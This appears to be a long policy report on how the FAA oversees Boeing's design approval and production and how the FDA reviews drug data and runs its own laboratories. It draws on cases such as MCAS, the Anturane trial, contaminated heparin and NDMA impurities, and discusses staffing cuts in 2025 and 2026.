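The FAA changed its own practice first. When it recertified the MAX in November 2020, it made the findings on the design changes itself instead of delegating them to Boeing, HSToday reported.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the next month. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must review the assumptions the design makes about how pilots will behave. It must also approve the people companies choose for their ODAs, and it can fine companies that interfere with those people's work. These measures closely match what went wrong with MCAS, but they still depend on FAA staff who can recognise a bad assumption.

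The FAA has been slow to put these changes into practice. In 2021 it said it would carry out all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations by 2025, according to a Bloomberg story on Airfreight News. Boeing said in the same story that it had already made several of the improvements. Two recommendations remain open. One is to update the Changed Product Rule, under which Boeing added MCAS to a design from 1967, to account for new technology. The FAA did not add the law's provisions on ODA members to its main ODA order until fiscal 2025.

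The law also set up an expert panel on Boeing's ODA and safety culture. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, which suggests that the panel thought Boeing had the most to fix. The FAA must still judge whether Boeing has changed, which is harder than checking that it has written a new procedure.

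The panel reported in February 2024, a few weeks after a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That accident came from bad assembly, so attention moved from how the FAA approves designs to how it oversees factories. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, published in October 2024, found that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production was not effective.

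FAA inspectors carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when FAA policy required only 54. But the inspectors chose what to look at, often picking areas they already knew, and rarely visited outside the weekday first shift. The final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and the FAA had no record of which ones its inspectors had covered. Inspectors classed only three of the 107 inspection and testing violations at the 737 plant as systemic, so Boeing did not have to look for the root causes of the others.

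They had also missed a basic check on suppliers. A "first article inspection" shows whether a production process can make a part that matches the design. Boeing could document a complete inspection for only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections, which was also the only section without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first inspection on the 534th section it built. An FAA inspector could have noticed this by asking for the inspection records, even without the expertise of Boeing's engineers.

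The FAA was also slow to resolve complaints of pressure. The DOT Office of Inspector General reviewed 34 allegations of interference with ODA members. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days. An engineer who hears nothing about a complaint for a year may reasonably decide not to make another. The FAA accepted all 16 of the audit's recommendations.

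### Alternate weeks

The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In August 2023, some FAA managers wanted to return the task to Boeing, and the official who drafted the request believed the aircraft had steadily improved. The inspector general ran a regression on that official's own data and found that the average number of issues at a final 737 inspection was rising by 0.091 a month, or nearly three over the 32 months to July 2023. More careful inspection could explain part of the increase, but the data do not support a claim of steady improvement. The managers behind the request did not know that colleagues were investigating complaints of pressure, and the FAA could not produce any criteria for returning the task. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the door plug blew out.

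The FAA's next attempt at delegation was better. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. From September, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. On July 17, 2026, the FAA announced that inspections over eight months had produced "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). It let Boeing resume issuing them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20.

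Alternating weeks between the FAA and Boeing's staff is a sensible design, because a bad batch of parts or a new assembly method should affect the aircraft each inspects about equally. It also put Boeing's staff back on final inspections. FAA managers had pointed out that, until this happened, they could not tell whether Boeing's protections against pressure on those staff worked. If the staff had been approving aircraft without proper checks, they would probably have reported fewer problems than the FAA did.

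But the number of findings depends on both how many defects an aircraft has and what share of them the inspector catches. Suppose an aircraft inspected in an FAA week has 10 visible defects and the inspector finds 80 percent of them, while an aircraft inspected in a Boeing week has 16 and the inspector finds half. Both inspections produce eight findings, but the first aircraft leaves with two visible defects and the second with eight. This could happen if the factory took more care in the weeks when it expected the FAA. Equal care in both weeks may be more likely, but we can't tell which happened from the number of findings alone.

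Rare defects are even harder to compare. Suppose that each side inspected 200 aircraft and that one aircraft in 500 had a serious defect that a final inspection could reveal. Each side would have a 67 percent chance (0.998^200) of seeing no such defect. If the defect were twice as common in Boeing's weeks, Boeing's inspectors would still have a 45 percent chance of seeing none. The FAA's announcement does not give the number of aircraft or findings, or define "comparable". The inspector general had asked for specific, measurable criteria, and outsiders cannot tell whether the FAA set any in advance.

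A stronger test would have FAA inspectors re-examine a random sample of aircraft that Boeing's staff had just passed, without telling the staff which ones. This would directly measure what the staff miss. The checks could also continue now that Boeing has the task back. Pressure to deliver is more likely to return now that everyone involved knows the trial is over.

Even a perfect result from the comparison would apply only to the last step of production. Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines aircraft in October 2023, when only FAA employees could issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, so the FAA's own final check did not prevent that accident. A factory photograph shows the door plug without bolts in three places, and missing bolts like these are easy to overlook once the cabin wall covers the area. The comparison also does not show how the FAA and Boeing would handle another MCAS,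 which was a failure of design approval.

### Too few inspectors

The FAA's best argument for returning the task is that its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they might see a missing bolt. This requires enough inspectors. The agency hired 338 safety inspectors in fiscal 2025 and lost 424, according to its *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. At the end of that year, it had 57 non-supervisory inspectors for the manufacture of large transport aircraft, and it forecasts 53 for each of the next two years.

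Recruitment is slow because the work requires experience. The average age of new employees in the FAA's safety organisation is 46. The agency competes with the companies it oversees to hire them, even though it has its own pay system. The FAA planned to hire 90 engineers in fiscal 2026, up from 60 the year before.

In March 2026 the department's deputy inspector general, Mitch Behm, told Congress that staff shortages made it hard for the FAA to complete all its required inspections and keep its institutional knowledge. The FAA also sometimes inspects by video what an inspector would usually need to see in person, according to Behm's remarks in Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026), so the inspector depends on someone at the company to point the camera.

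## How did the FDA build a staff able to re-examine companies' drug data?

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must normally send the FDA the individual measurements from every patient in its main trials, and FDA statisticians repeat the important calculations themselves. This gives them much more to check than an FAA inspector working by video, who sees only what the company's camera shows.

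Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object in time. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, held up the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking for better data. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects and harmed thousands of children abroad. In 1962 Congress barred companies from selling a new drug without the FDA's approval and required them to prove, in well-controlled studies, that it works. The agency then needed statisticians as well as physicians to judge clinical trials.

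### From application to decision

A drug application can run to 100,000 pages (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*). It contains the proposed label, the drug's chemistry, the results of all earlier studies and a description of how the company will make the drug. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. A team from several disciplines then divides up the work.

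| Reviewer | Main question |
|---|---|
| Physician | Do the benefits outweigh the harms for the intended patients? |
| Statistician | Do the data support the claimed effect, and does it survive other reasonable analyses? |
| Clinical pharmacologist | Is the dose right, including for people with, say, weak kidneys? |
| Toxicologist | Do the animal studies point to harms that the human trials could have missed? |
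| Chemist | Can the company make the same product every time? |
| Inspector | Do hospital records match the submitted data, and does the factory follow the rules? |

The statistician receives two kinds of dataset. One lists what happened to each patient, such as visits, test results and side effects. The other arranges the same information for analysis, and usually comes with the company's definitions and computer code. The statistician first tries to reproduce the company's main result, then repeats the analysis with different choices, such as counting patients who dropped out as failures or leaving out one hospital with unusually good results. The physician reads individual case records, especially those of patients who died or stopped taking the drug.

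For a difficult application, the FDA can call a public meeting of an advisory committee, a panel of outside physicians, statisticians and other experts. The committee reads the company's analysis alongside the FDA's and votes on questions the FDA sets. The vote does not bind the agency, but the meeting lets specialists who work for neither side examine both analyses.

A senior FDA official then either approves the drug or sends the company a "complete response letter", which lists what is wrong with the application. An approval specifies the dose, the patients and the warnings, so a hurried review can do harm even when the drug deserves to be on the market. Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate from the early 2000s that the FDA received 100 to 150 new-drug applications a year and approved about 60 percent of them.

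### The Anturane trial

A company's report can mislead even if every sentence is accurate, because the company decided which patients to count and how to classify what happened to them. A reviewer who has the patient data can make those decisions differently and see whether the result changes.

The drug Anturane (sulfinpyrazone) shows how much re-examining a company's data can matter. It was already on sale for gout when its maker, Ciba-Geigy, sponsored a large trial in people who had recently had a heart attack. The results, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, suggested that the drug cut sudden deaths by about three quarters in the months when patients were most at risk. Ciba-Geigy asked the FDA to approve it for these patients.

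FDA reviewers re-examined the records of the patients who had died. They found that the trial's staff had applied the definition of "sudden death" inconsistently, and that the errors tended to favour the drug. The organisers had also excluded 71 patients as ineligible after the trial had begun, and the death rates among those patients differed between the two groups.

| Patients counted | Deaths on Anturane | Deaths on placebo |
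|---|---|---|
| Those the organisers kept | 64 of 775 (8.3%) | 85 of 783 (10.9%) |
| Those they excluded | 10 of 38 (26.3%) | 4 of 33 (12.1%) |
| Everyone in the trial | 74 of 813 (9.1%) | 89 of 816 (10.9%) |

With the excluded patients restored, chance alone would produce a difference in deaths at least this large about one time in five. The FDA refused to approve the new use, and two of its reviewers, Robert Temple and Gordon Pledger, explained why in the same journal in 1980. The journal's expert referees had missed these problems, probably because they saw only the manuscript.

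An overseer needs the data, the skill to analyze it and the power to act on the findings. If the FDA had lacked the power to refuse approval, its critique would have been just another article in a scientific dispute, and Ciba-Geigy could have promoted the drug to heart patients in the meantime. That power also makes companies cooperate, since an unanswered question delays the sale of the product. The FAA could also have withheld approval from the 737 MAX, but it received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis.

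The FDA's leaders can still set their staff's analysis aside. In November 2020 an FDA statistician argued that the evidence for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which had succeeded in one large trial and failed in another, did not establish a benefit. Ten of the 11 advisory committee members voted against treating the successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the next year anyway, because it reduced plaques in the brain that might be linked to the disease. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely the agency had worked with Biogen. The statistician's reanalysis did give outsiders a basis for objecting to the approval.

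### The bargain of 1992

Patients and companies complained about long waits for drug approvals in the 1980s, but Congress was unwilling to pay for many more reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) made the companies pay for them, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews.

The FDA promises to either approve or refuse 90 percent of applications on time. The goal is ten months for a standard drug and six for a "priority" drug, one that could be a significant improvement on existing treatments. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the clock now starts after the 60-day check, so the limits are about 12 and eight months from submission.

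For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit an application with clinical data, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. It also pays an annual programme fee of $416,857 for each approved product covered by the scheme. The law sets the rates so that application fees bring in 20 percent of the revenue and programme fees 80 percent (Federal Register). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, puts the year's base revenue at about $1.5 billion before adjustments for inflation and other factors (*FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*).

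Fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA planned to spend on new-drug reviews in 2008. By the early 2020s, industry fees of all kinds, including those on generic medicines, covered about two thirds of the agency's whole human-drug programme.

The money paid for a much larger staff. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). By October 2024 the centre had 6,044. These totals include support staff, and the centre took on other duties over the period, so the number of reviewers per application grew less. Reviews also became much faster.

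The deadlines were only part of the reason reviews became faster. Carpenter and colleagues analysed 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated the effect of staffing separately from that of the deadlines. In their model, 100 extra employees were associated with a roughly 10 percent higher chance that a drug still under review would be approved in a given month.

Congress has to renew the fee law every five years, and the current version expires at the end of September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry. The agency dismissed most of its negotiators in April 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in FDA Law Blog's *Reports Document FDA Review Delays* (2025). RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that the agency nevertheless told industry groups in May 2026 that the technical negotiations were over. Congress still has to pass the law, and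 RAPS suggested in November that the midterm election results could influence the renewal.

### Do fees and deadlines buy leniency?

The FDA generally does not earn more by approving more drugs, although an agency that depends on industry money might still be expected to please the industry. A company pays the application fee before it knows the decision. An approved drug does bring in a yearly programme fee, but the law fixes the total revenue first and then divides it among the companies, so one more approval mainly reduces what each of the others pays.

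The industry gains more influence because the law that funds many FDA salaries must be renewed every five years, and the agency's main evidence that it deserves renewal is its record of meeting deadlines. A missed deadline is obvious immediately, while a poor decision may take years to come to light, if it ever does. The FDA is therefore under pressure to decide quickly, which is different from pressure to approve drugs.

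The deadlines changed the timing of FDA approvals. Carpenter and colleagues calculated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. For priority drugs under the fee law, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth, and the likelihood dropped steeply by the eighth. Before the law, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. For standard drugs, approval was most likely in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth after Congress shortened the deadline in 1997.

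There is more dispute about whether the rush made drugs less safe. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved shortly before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. Of the drugs approved shortly before the deadline, 14 percent later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 percent of the others. A severe safety problem meant that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

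The FDA said it could not replicate these figures. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, said the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

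In July Carpenter published a correction, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* summarised. He admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had omitted many too. The new rates were 15 percent for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent for 226 others. The conclusion held, although the gap narrowed from roughly fivefold to threefold.

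Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If five of the 13 were misclassified, the first rate would fall to 9 percent. This is why the two sides argued so much over individual approval dates and warnings.

The larger study by Carpenter and colleagues in 2012 took account of the disease each drug treated, how new the drug was and how experienced the company was. Approval in the last two months before the deadline multiplied the odds of a later black box warning by 3.27 and of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. Based on records of advisory committee meetings, the study suggested that this happens because the FDA runs short of time at the end of a review, when it should be settling the label and the plan for managing risks.

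FDA economists also disputed this study. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said it contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. They said the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they corrected for both. They worked for the agency under criticism, which is a reason to read their reanalysis carefully but not to dismiss it.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), a team outside the FDA, later found a weaker version of the same pattern in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*. They followed 222 drugs and biologics approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of nearly 12 years. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many later safety events (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many events, so speed alone does not seem to be the danger.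 Straightforward drugs probably get approved quickly and turn out to be safe, while drugs with awkward data take reviewers up to the deadline and would have been riskier under any schedule.

Two other studies, both with FDA economists as co-authors, support the agency's position, though they addressed somewhat different questions. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of these warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. That is evidence against a general fall in safety, but the deadline could still have made some decisions worse while extra reviewers improved most of them. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that reviewers mostly could not have foreseen the later problems from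 the data they had. If so, another month with the same data would have prevented few of those problems.

Rushing also happens without a legal deadline. Cohen and colleagues found that the FDA issued about 15 percent of its approvals in December, when an even spread would give about 8 percent. The surge was larger in their sample from Europe and Asia, where the formal time limits differ. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported side effects, even after allowing for the type of disease and other differences. The researchers suggested that regulators try to finish pending reviews before the holidays. They proposed spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or giving some drugs from busy periods a second review before final approval.

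Together, the studies make it fairly likely that an approaching deadline lowers the quality of some reviews. Neither can show that time pressure turns a refusal into an approval, because Carpenter and colleagues left rejected drugs out of their analysis and Cohen and colleagues could not see when regulators had rejected a drug. Neither study measured what patients gained from getting a good drug sooner. A regulator that copied the American system could keep the fees and soften the deadlines, for instance by letting reviewers take longer on a limited number of difficult cases without penalty.

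### Fewer staff since 2025

The fee system did not protect the FDA from cuts. In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced about 3,500 job losses at the agency (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). The FDA's net hiring data give the official figures for the two centres that review medicines.

| Employees | October 2024 | End of September 2025 | End of December 2025 |
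|---|---|---|---|
| Drug centre | 6,044 | 4,951 | 4,888 |
| Biologics centre | 1,373 | 1,149 | 1,122 |

Together the two centres lost 19 percent of their staff in 15 months. In fiscal 2025 the drug centre hired 126 people and lost 1,219. Even among posts that companies' fees were meant to fund, the FDA filled only 17 of the 44 planned for that year, according to its *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates*. By the end of December it had filled none of the 15 planned for fiscal 2026.

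Departures from the FDA's drug and biologics centres still outnumbered new hires in early 2026, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*. The agency's total workforce shrank by about 21 percent, or more than 4,400 people, between September 2024 and January 2026, MedTech Dive reported from federal personnel data. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

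The official tables do not separate reviewers from other staff. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told senators in 2025 that the layoffs had not included any scientific reviewers or inspectors. He said about 1,900 people had been laid off and another 1,200 were taking early retirement, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy. His claim about reviewers covered only layoffs, so some reviewers may have retired or resigned.

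Losing support staff also leaves the remaining reviewers with less time. FDA Law Blog relayed accounts of reviewers doing the work of departed colleagues and leaders on top of their own. In the same month, the FDA said that layoffs and a lack of access to scientific journals had slowed its response to an appeal by the drug company Vanda (BioCentury's *It’s official* (2025)).

The evidence on deadlines is mixed. Makary said that the FDA was on track to meet all its targets (RAPS, *FDA proposes FY 2026 budget, Makary offers details*). Analysts at RBC Capital Markets found that the agency missed 11 percent of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4 percent (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*). But an Endpoints News analysis of the 53 novel drugs and biologics approved in 2025 found that reviewers had met nearly all their deadlines (The FDA Group,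 *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*).

Both counts could be right. RBC looked at a single quarter, in which a few late decisions can change the percentage a lot. Endpoints looked only at drugs approved by the end of the year, so it would have missed any overdue drugs still awaiting a decision.

Neither count measures how carefully the FDA reviewed the data. An agency with fewer people and the same deadlines will probably prioritize the deadlines, since its funding depends on them, and save time on work that outsiders can't see. A statistician might reproduce the company's main result but skip the alternative analyses, or a physician might read fewer case records. Missed deadlines are much easier to count, but it would help to know how many analyses reviewers rerun per application and how often this changes a decision or a label.

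Hiring will not repair the damage quickly. A 2012 study cited in GAO's *FDA Workforce* (2022) found that the FDA's new scientific and technical staff took one to three years to learn the job. Eastern Research Group's *PDUFA VII/BsUFA III Hiring and Retention Assessment* (2025) found that, as recently as January 2025, the agency could generally attract and keep qualified people, helped by special pay powers. Even if it filled every vacancy in early 2027, some new reviewers would still be learning the job in 2030.

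## What do the FDA's own laboratories add?

The FDA's reviewers can reanalyze the data a company sends them, but a harmful impurity that nobody measured will not appear in the data. To find one, the agency needs a sample of the product and a chemist who knows how to test it, and its own laboratories provide both. Laboratory staff also develop test methods, run small clinical trials and study how new kinds of medicine work.

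| Laboratories | What their staff do | Size in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National Center for Toxicological Research (NCTR), Arkansas | Study how chemicals harm the body, for the FDA's other centres | 287 posts, $77.7 million |
| Drug centre | Test the quality of medicines, and run trials and computer models to answer regulatory questions | Within the centre's budget |
| Biologics centre | Study vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies, and review applications for them | Within the centre's budget |
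| Device centre | Test implants, scanners and software, and develop ways to test them | Within the centre's budget |
| Field laboratories | Test samples that inspectors collect | 401 posts, $223.9 million |

NCTR and the field laboratories together had about 3 percent of the FDA's posts and 4 percent of its budget, according to the agency's budget request to Congress, *Fiscal Year 2026*. More than two thirds of the field laboratories' money went to testing food. The field laboratories for human drugs had 136 posts and $37.9 million. Most of the drug centre's own testing takes place in St. Louis, former FDA deputy commissioner Howard Sklamberg said in RAPS's *FDA's St. Louis drug testing lab to remain open*.

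### Heparin that passed its tests

Heparin is a blood thinner extracted from pig intestines. In the winter of 2007 to 2008, dialysis patients who had received it suffered allergic-type reactions and sudden drops in blood pressure. Doctors at a children's hospital in St. Louis first noticed the pattern. Baxter, which supplied about half of the heparin used in the United States, began recalling its product in January 2008.

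The suspect heparin batches had passed the official quality tests. The main test measured how strongly a sample slowed clotting, and the contaminant slowed clotting too. FDA chemists and outside scientists therefore used nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how the atoms in a molecule are arranged, and capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by charge and size. Both methods revealed a substance that does not belong in heparin. In early March the FDA announced that the contaminant made up 5 to 20 percent of the contaminated samples.

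The agency published both methods at once so manufacturers and foreign regulators could check their own stocks. Two weeks later it identified the contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a cheap substance found in animal cartilage. Experiments published that April showed that it triggered reactions in human blood that release bradykinin, which lowers blood pressure. The body that writes American drug standards soon added both methods to the official test for heparin, so companies had to pass a test that had not existed six months earlier.

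The heparin case is strong evidence that an overseer needs to be able to run its own tests, but the FDA did not solve it alone. It relied on specialists at universities and a company. GAO found in 2010 that some of them had ties to heparin firms and that the FDA had not properly dealt with the risk this posed. Laboratory work also could not make up for a missed inspection. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied Baxter because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name.

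### Nitrosamines and rival laboratories

In June 2018 a customer of the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai asked about an unexplained signal in tests of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug. The signal came from NDMA, a nitrosamine that probably causes cancer in humans. The company had changed its production process years earlier, and the new combination of a solvent and a nitrite could form NDMA as a by-product, but nobody had been looking for it.

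FDA chemists developed and published a method sensitive enough to measure the impurity, and tested the tablets on sale. The worst contained about 20 micrograms of NDMA, about 200 times the FDA's daily limit of 0.096 micrograms. That limit should cause no more than one extra cancer among 100,000 people who take that amount every day for 70 years. The agency estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the drug every day for four years, the contamination would cause one additional cancer. Knowing the size of the risk mattered because patients who suddenly stopped taking the drug could have a stroke.

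The laboratory was just as useful when someone else reported a problem first. In 2019 Valisure, an online pharmacy that tests its medicines, reported more than two million nanograms of NDMA in a single tablet of the heartburn drug ranitidine. Its method heated the sample to 130°C, and FDA chemists found that the heat created NDMA. With a cooler method they measured far less, which showed that Valisure had greatly overstated the amount. Further tests showed that NDMA also builds up in ranitidine during ordinary storage, so in April 2020 the FDA asked companies to withdraw the drug altogether.

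A private laboratory found too much NDMA in 16 of 38 samples of the diabetes drug metformin. FDA chemists tested the same samples and found too much in only eight. The results differed because a common solvent can be mistaken for NDMA when an instrument does not measure mass precisely enough. Without its own chemists, the FDA would have had to choose between the private laboratory's figures and the manufacturers' denials.

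The FDA then asked all drug makers to check their products for nitrosamines. But a customer and an online pharmacy had found them first, in drugs that millions of people had taken for years. The FDA's laboratories have been better at finding out what is wrong once someone suspects a problem than at finding problems nobody suspects.

### A new test for heart rhythm

Some drugs cause torsades de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. After several such drugs left the market, regulators in 2005 agreed on two screening tests. One checks whether a drug blocks hERG, a channel through which potassium leaves heart cells. The other, the "thorough QT study", gives the drug to volunteers and checks whether it lengthens the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover. Regulators worry about an average increase of as little as five milliseconds.

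These tests catch dangerous drugs but also flag safe ones. Verapamil, an old heart drug, blocks hERG but hardly ever causes torsades, because it also blocks calcium channels, which offsets the effect. Companies were probably abandoning useful compounds because of test results that only weakly predicted torsades.

In 2013 FDA scientists joined companies, universities and foreign regulators to design a better test, the Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA). It has four steps:

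1. Measure how the drug affects several of the heart's ion channels, not just hERG.
2. Enter the results into a computer model of a human heart cell, which calculates their combined effect.
3. Test the drug on heart cells grown from human stem cells, in case the model has left something out.
4. Look for unexpected effects in the heart recordings of the first people to take the drug.

Experts sorted 28 existing drugs into low, intermediate and high risk. The FDA's modellers used 12 of them to build their measure of risk and kept the other 16 to test it. Ten laboratories tested all 28 on stem-cell heart tissue. The FDA also ran a trial in which 22 volunteers took four drugs and a placebo in turn. The trial showed that a detailed heart recording can distinguish a drug that blocks only hERG from one that also blocks the offsetting channels.

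Since 2022, international guidelines have let companies combine laboratory results with early clinical data, in some cases instead of running a thorough QT study. The computer model is optional and may be more complex than necessary. The pharmacologist Hitesh Mistry showed in 2018 that adding up a drug's effects on a few channels sorted the drugs about as well as the model did. With only 28 drugs, it is hard to tell which approach would do better on new ones.

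Still, no single company had much reason to do this work, since its competitors would have benefited just as much. The project also left the FDA with people who know the model's weaknesses because they built it. Reviewers can ask them whether to trust a heart simulation that a company submits.

In 2018 the device centre's engineers tried a more ambitious kind of simulation, comparing two types of breast scanner on 2,986 computer-generated patients, with software instead of radiologists reading the images. The newer scanner performed better, as it had in a trial with real women. That result was already known, so matching it was easier than predicting a new one would have been, but the exercise gave the centre experience with a kind of evidence that companies increasingly want to submit.

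### Sunscreen in the blood

Many sunscreen ingredients went on sale decades ago, when regulators assumed they stayed on the skin. The FDA wanted companies to measure how much enters the blood when people use the products heavily. It received little data, so its drug centre's applied scientists designed a trial themselves, and a clinic in Wisconsin ran it.

Twenty-four volunteers each used one of four sunscreens, covering three quarters of their skin four times a day for four days. The FDA wants further studies on cancer and reproduction when an ingredient exceeds 0.5 nanograms per millilitre of blood. All four active ingredients exceeded that threshold. Oxybenzone reached average peaks of about 170 to 210 nanograms per millilitre, at least 340 times the threshold. In a second trial, with 48 volunteers and six ingredients, every ingredient passed the threshold after a single application, so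 exceeding it does not require such heavy use.

Neither trial showed that sunscreen is harmful, and the FDA told people to keep using it. The companies' main reason for not doing the further studies had been that the ingredients were not absorbed. The results took away that reason but did not make the companies do the studies. When the FDA renewed its proposal in 2021, it still lacked the safety data it wanted on 12 of the 16 ingredients.

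### Scientists who also review

Of the FDA's centres, the biologics centre links its laboratories most closely to product approval. For more than 75 years it has employed "researcher-reviewers", who run experiments and also judge companies' applications, according to the FDA's *Science & Research (Biologics)*. On a review team, they examine the scientific rationale for a product and how the company makes it and tests each batch, while other reviewers handle the animal studies, clinical results and statistics.

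This division of labour makes sense for biologics. A chemist can fully describe a simple drug molecule, but a vaccine or cell therapy depends heavily on how the company makes it, and a small change in production can alter the product. Someone who has grown similar cells knows which steps tend to go wrong and what a company might leave out of its description. The centre's scientists also help prepare the reference materials that manufacturers use each year to measure the strength of flu vaccines, so companies and the FDA depend on each other's laboratory skills.

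Research can also help the FDA recruit, because a young biologist who would not want to read applications all day may accept a post that includes a laboratory and the chance to publish. Reviewers who run their own experiments have to keep up with their field, so their knowledge goes out of date more slowly than that of a specialist who leaves industry for a desk job.

The FDA believes that the combination makes its reviews more efficient and effective. This is plausible, but it is the agency's judgment of its own programme. A proper test would compare the problems that researcher-reviewers and full-time reviewers found in similar applications, and the time they took. Outside scientists do visit the centre's laboratories to assess the quality of the research. An advisory committee approves their report, and FDA managers use it when deciding which work to fund.

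### Cost, duplication and time

The case for the FDA's laboratories depends on whether each project helps the agency make a decision, and it is weaker for general toxicology than for the chemists in St. Louis. The simplest objection is that the money could pay for more reviewers. At NCTR's 2025 cost of about $270,000 per post, including equipment and contractors, closing the centre might pay for a few hundred, but they could not have found the contaminant in heparin.

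Universities often do some of this work. The heart-cell model in CiPA, for example, began at a university. But academic scientists get little credit for testing 38 batches of metformin, and they cannot drop their projects to investigate when patients start collapsing. The FDA also needs results that will withstand a challenge from a company's lawyers.

The two kinds of science can lead to different conclusions. In a joint programme on bisphenol A, a chemical in food packaging, NCTR gave rats five doses and shared animals and tissue with 14 university teams. In 2018 the FDA concluded that current uses were safe, but several of the university scientists disagreed. They pointed to effects at the lowest dose, which the FDA had discounted partly because higher doses did not produce them. The European Union's food safety authority later cut its safe daily intake for the chemical by a factor of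 20,000, mainly because of studies of the immune system. An overseer with its own laboratory can still interpret results differently from other competent scientists, and it may trust its own methods too much.

A more serious problem is that research takes time away from reviewing applications, and reviews have deadlines while experiments usually do not. The biologics centre limits this by having only some of its reviewers do research, and only for part of their time. If managers cut research time whenever reviews pile up, the laboratory will slowly decline without anyone having decided to close it.

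In *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2007), a subcommittee of outside experts from the FDA's Science Board, which advises the commissioner, concluded that much of the agency had already decayed in this way. It said that the FDA's scientific base had eroded and that its scientists could not keep up with new fields such as nanotechnology and medical imaging. It blamed years in which Congress had given the FDA more duties without enough money to carry them out. The subcommittee's chair worked for the drug company Eli Lilly, but a company that wanted a weak regulator is unlikely to have asked Congress to strengthen it.

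In the same year, the FDA planned to close several field laboratories, including its only one for radioactive contamination. Pink Sheet's *Dingell Says Lab Closures “Frightening,” FDA District Chief Expects Problems* reported that leaders of the House committee that oversees the agency called the plan a threat to national security. The FDA dropped it a few months before the heparin crisis began.

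### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The FDA's laboratories are more exposed to budget cuts than its reviewers. Industry fees pay for much of the review work, but NCTR and nearly all the field laboratories depend on money that Congress appropriates each year.

In March 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, said it was ending the lease on the St. Louis drug laboratory. Officials reversed the decision within days, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *St. Louis FDA lab dodges federal DOGE threat, will remain open* (2025).

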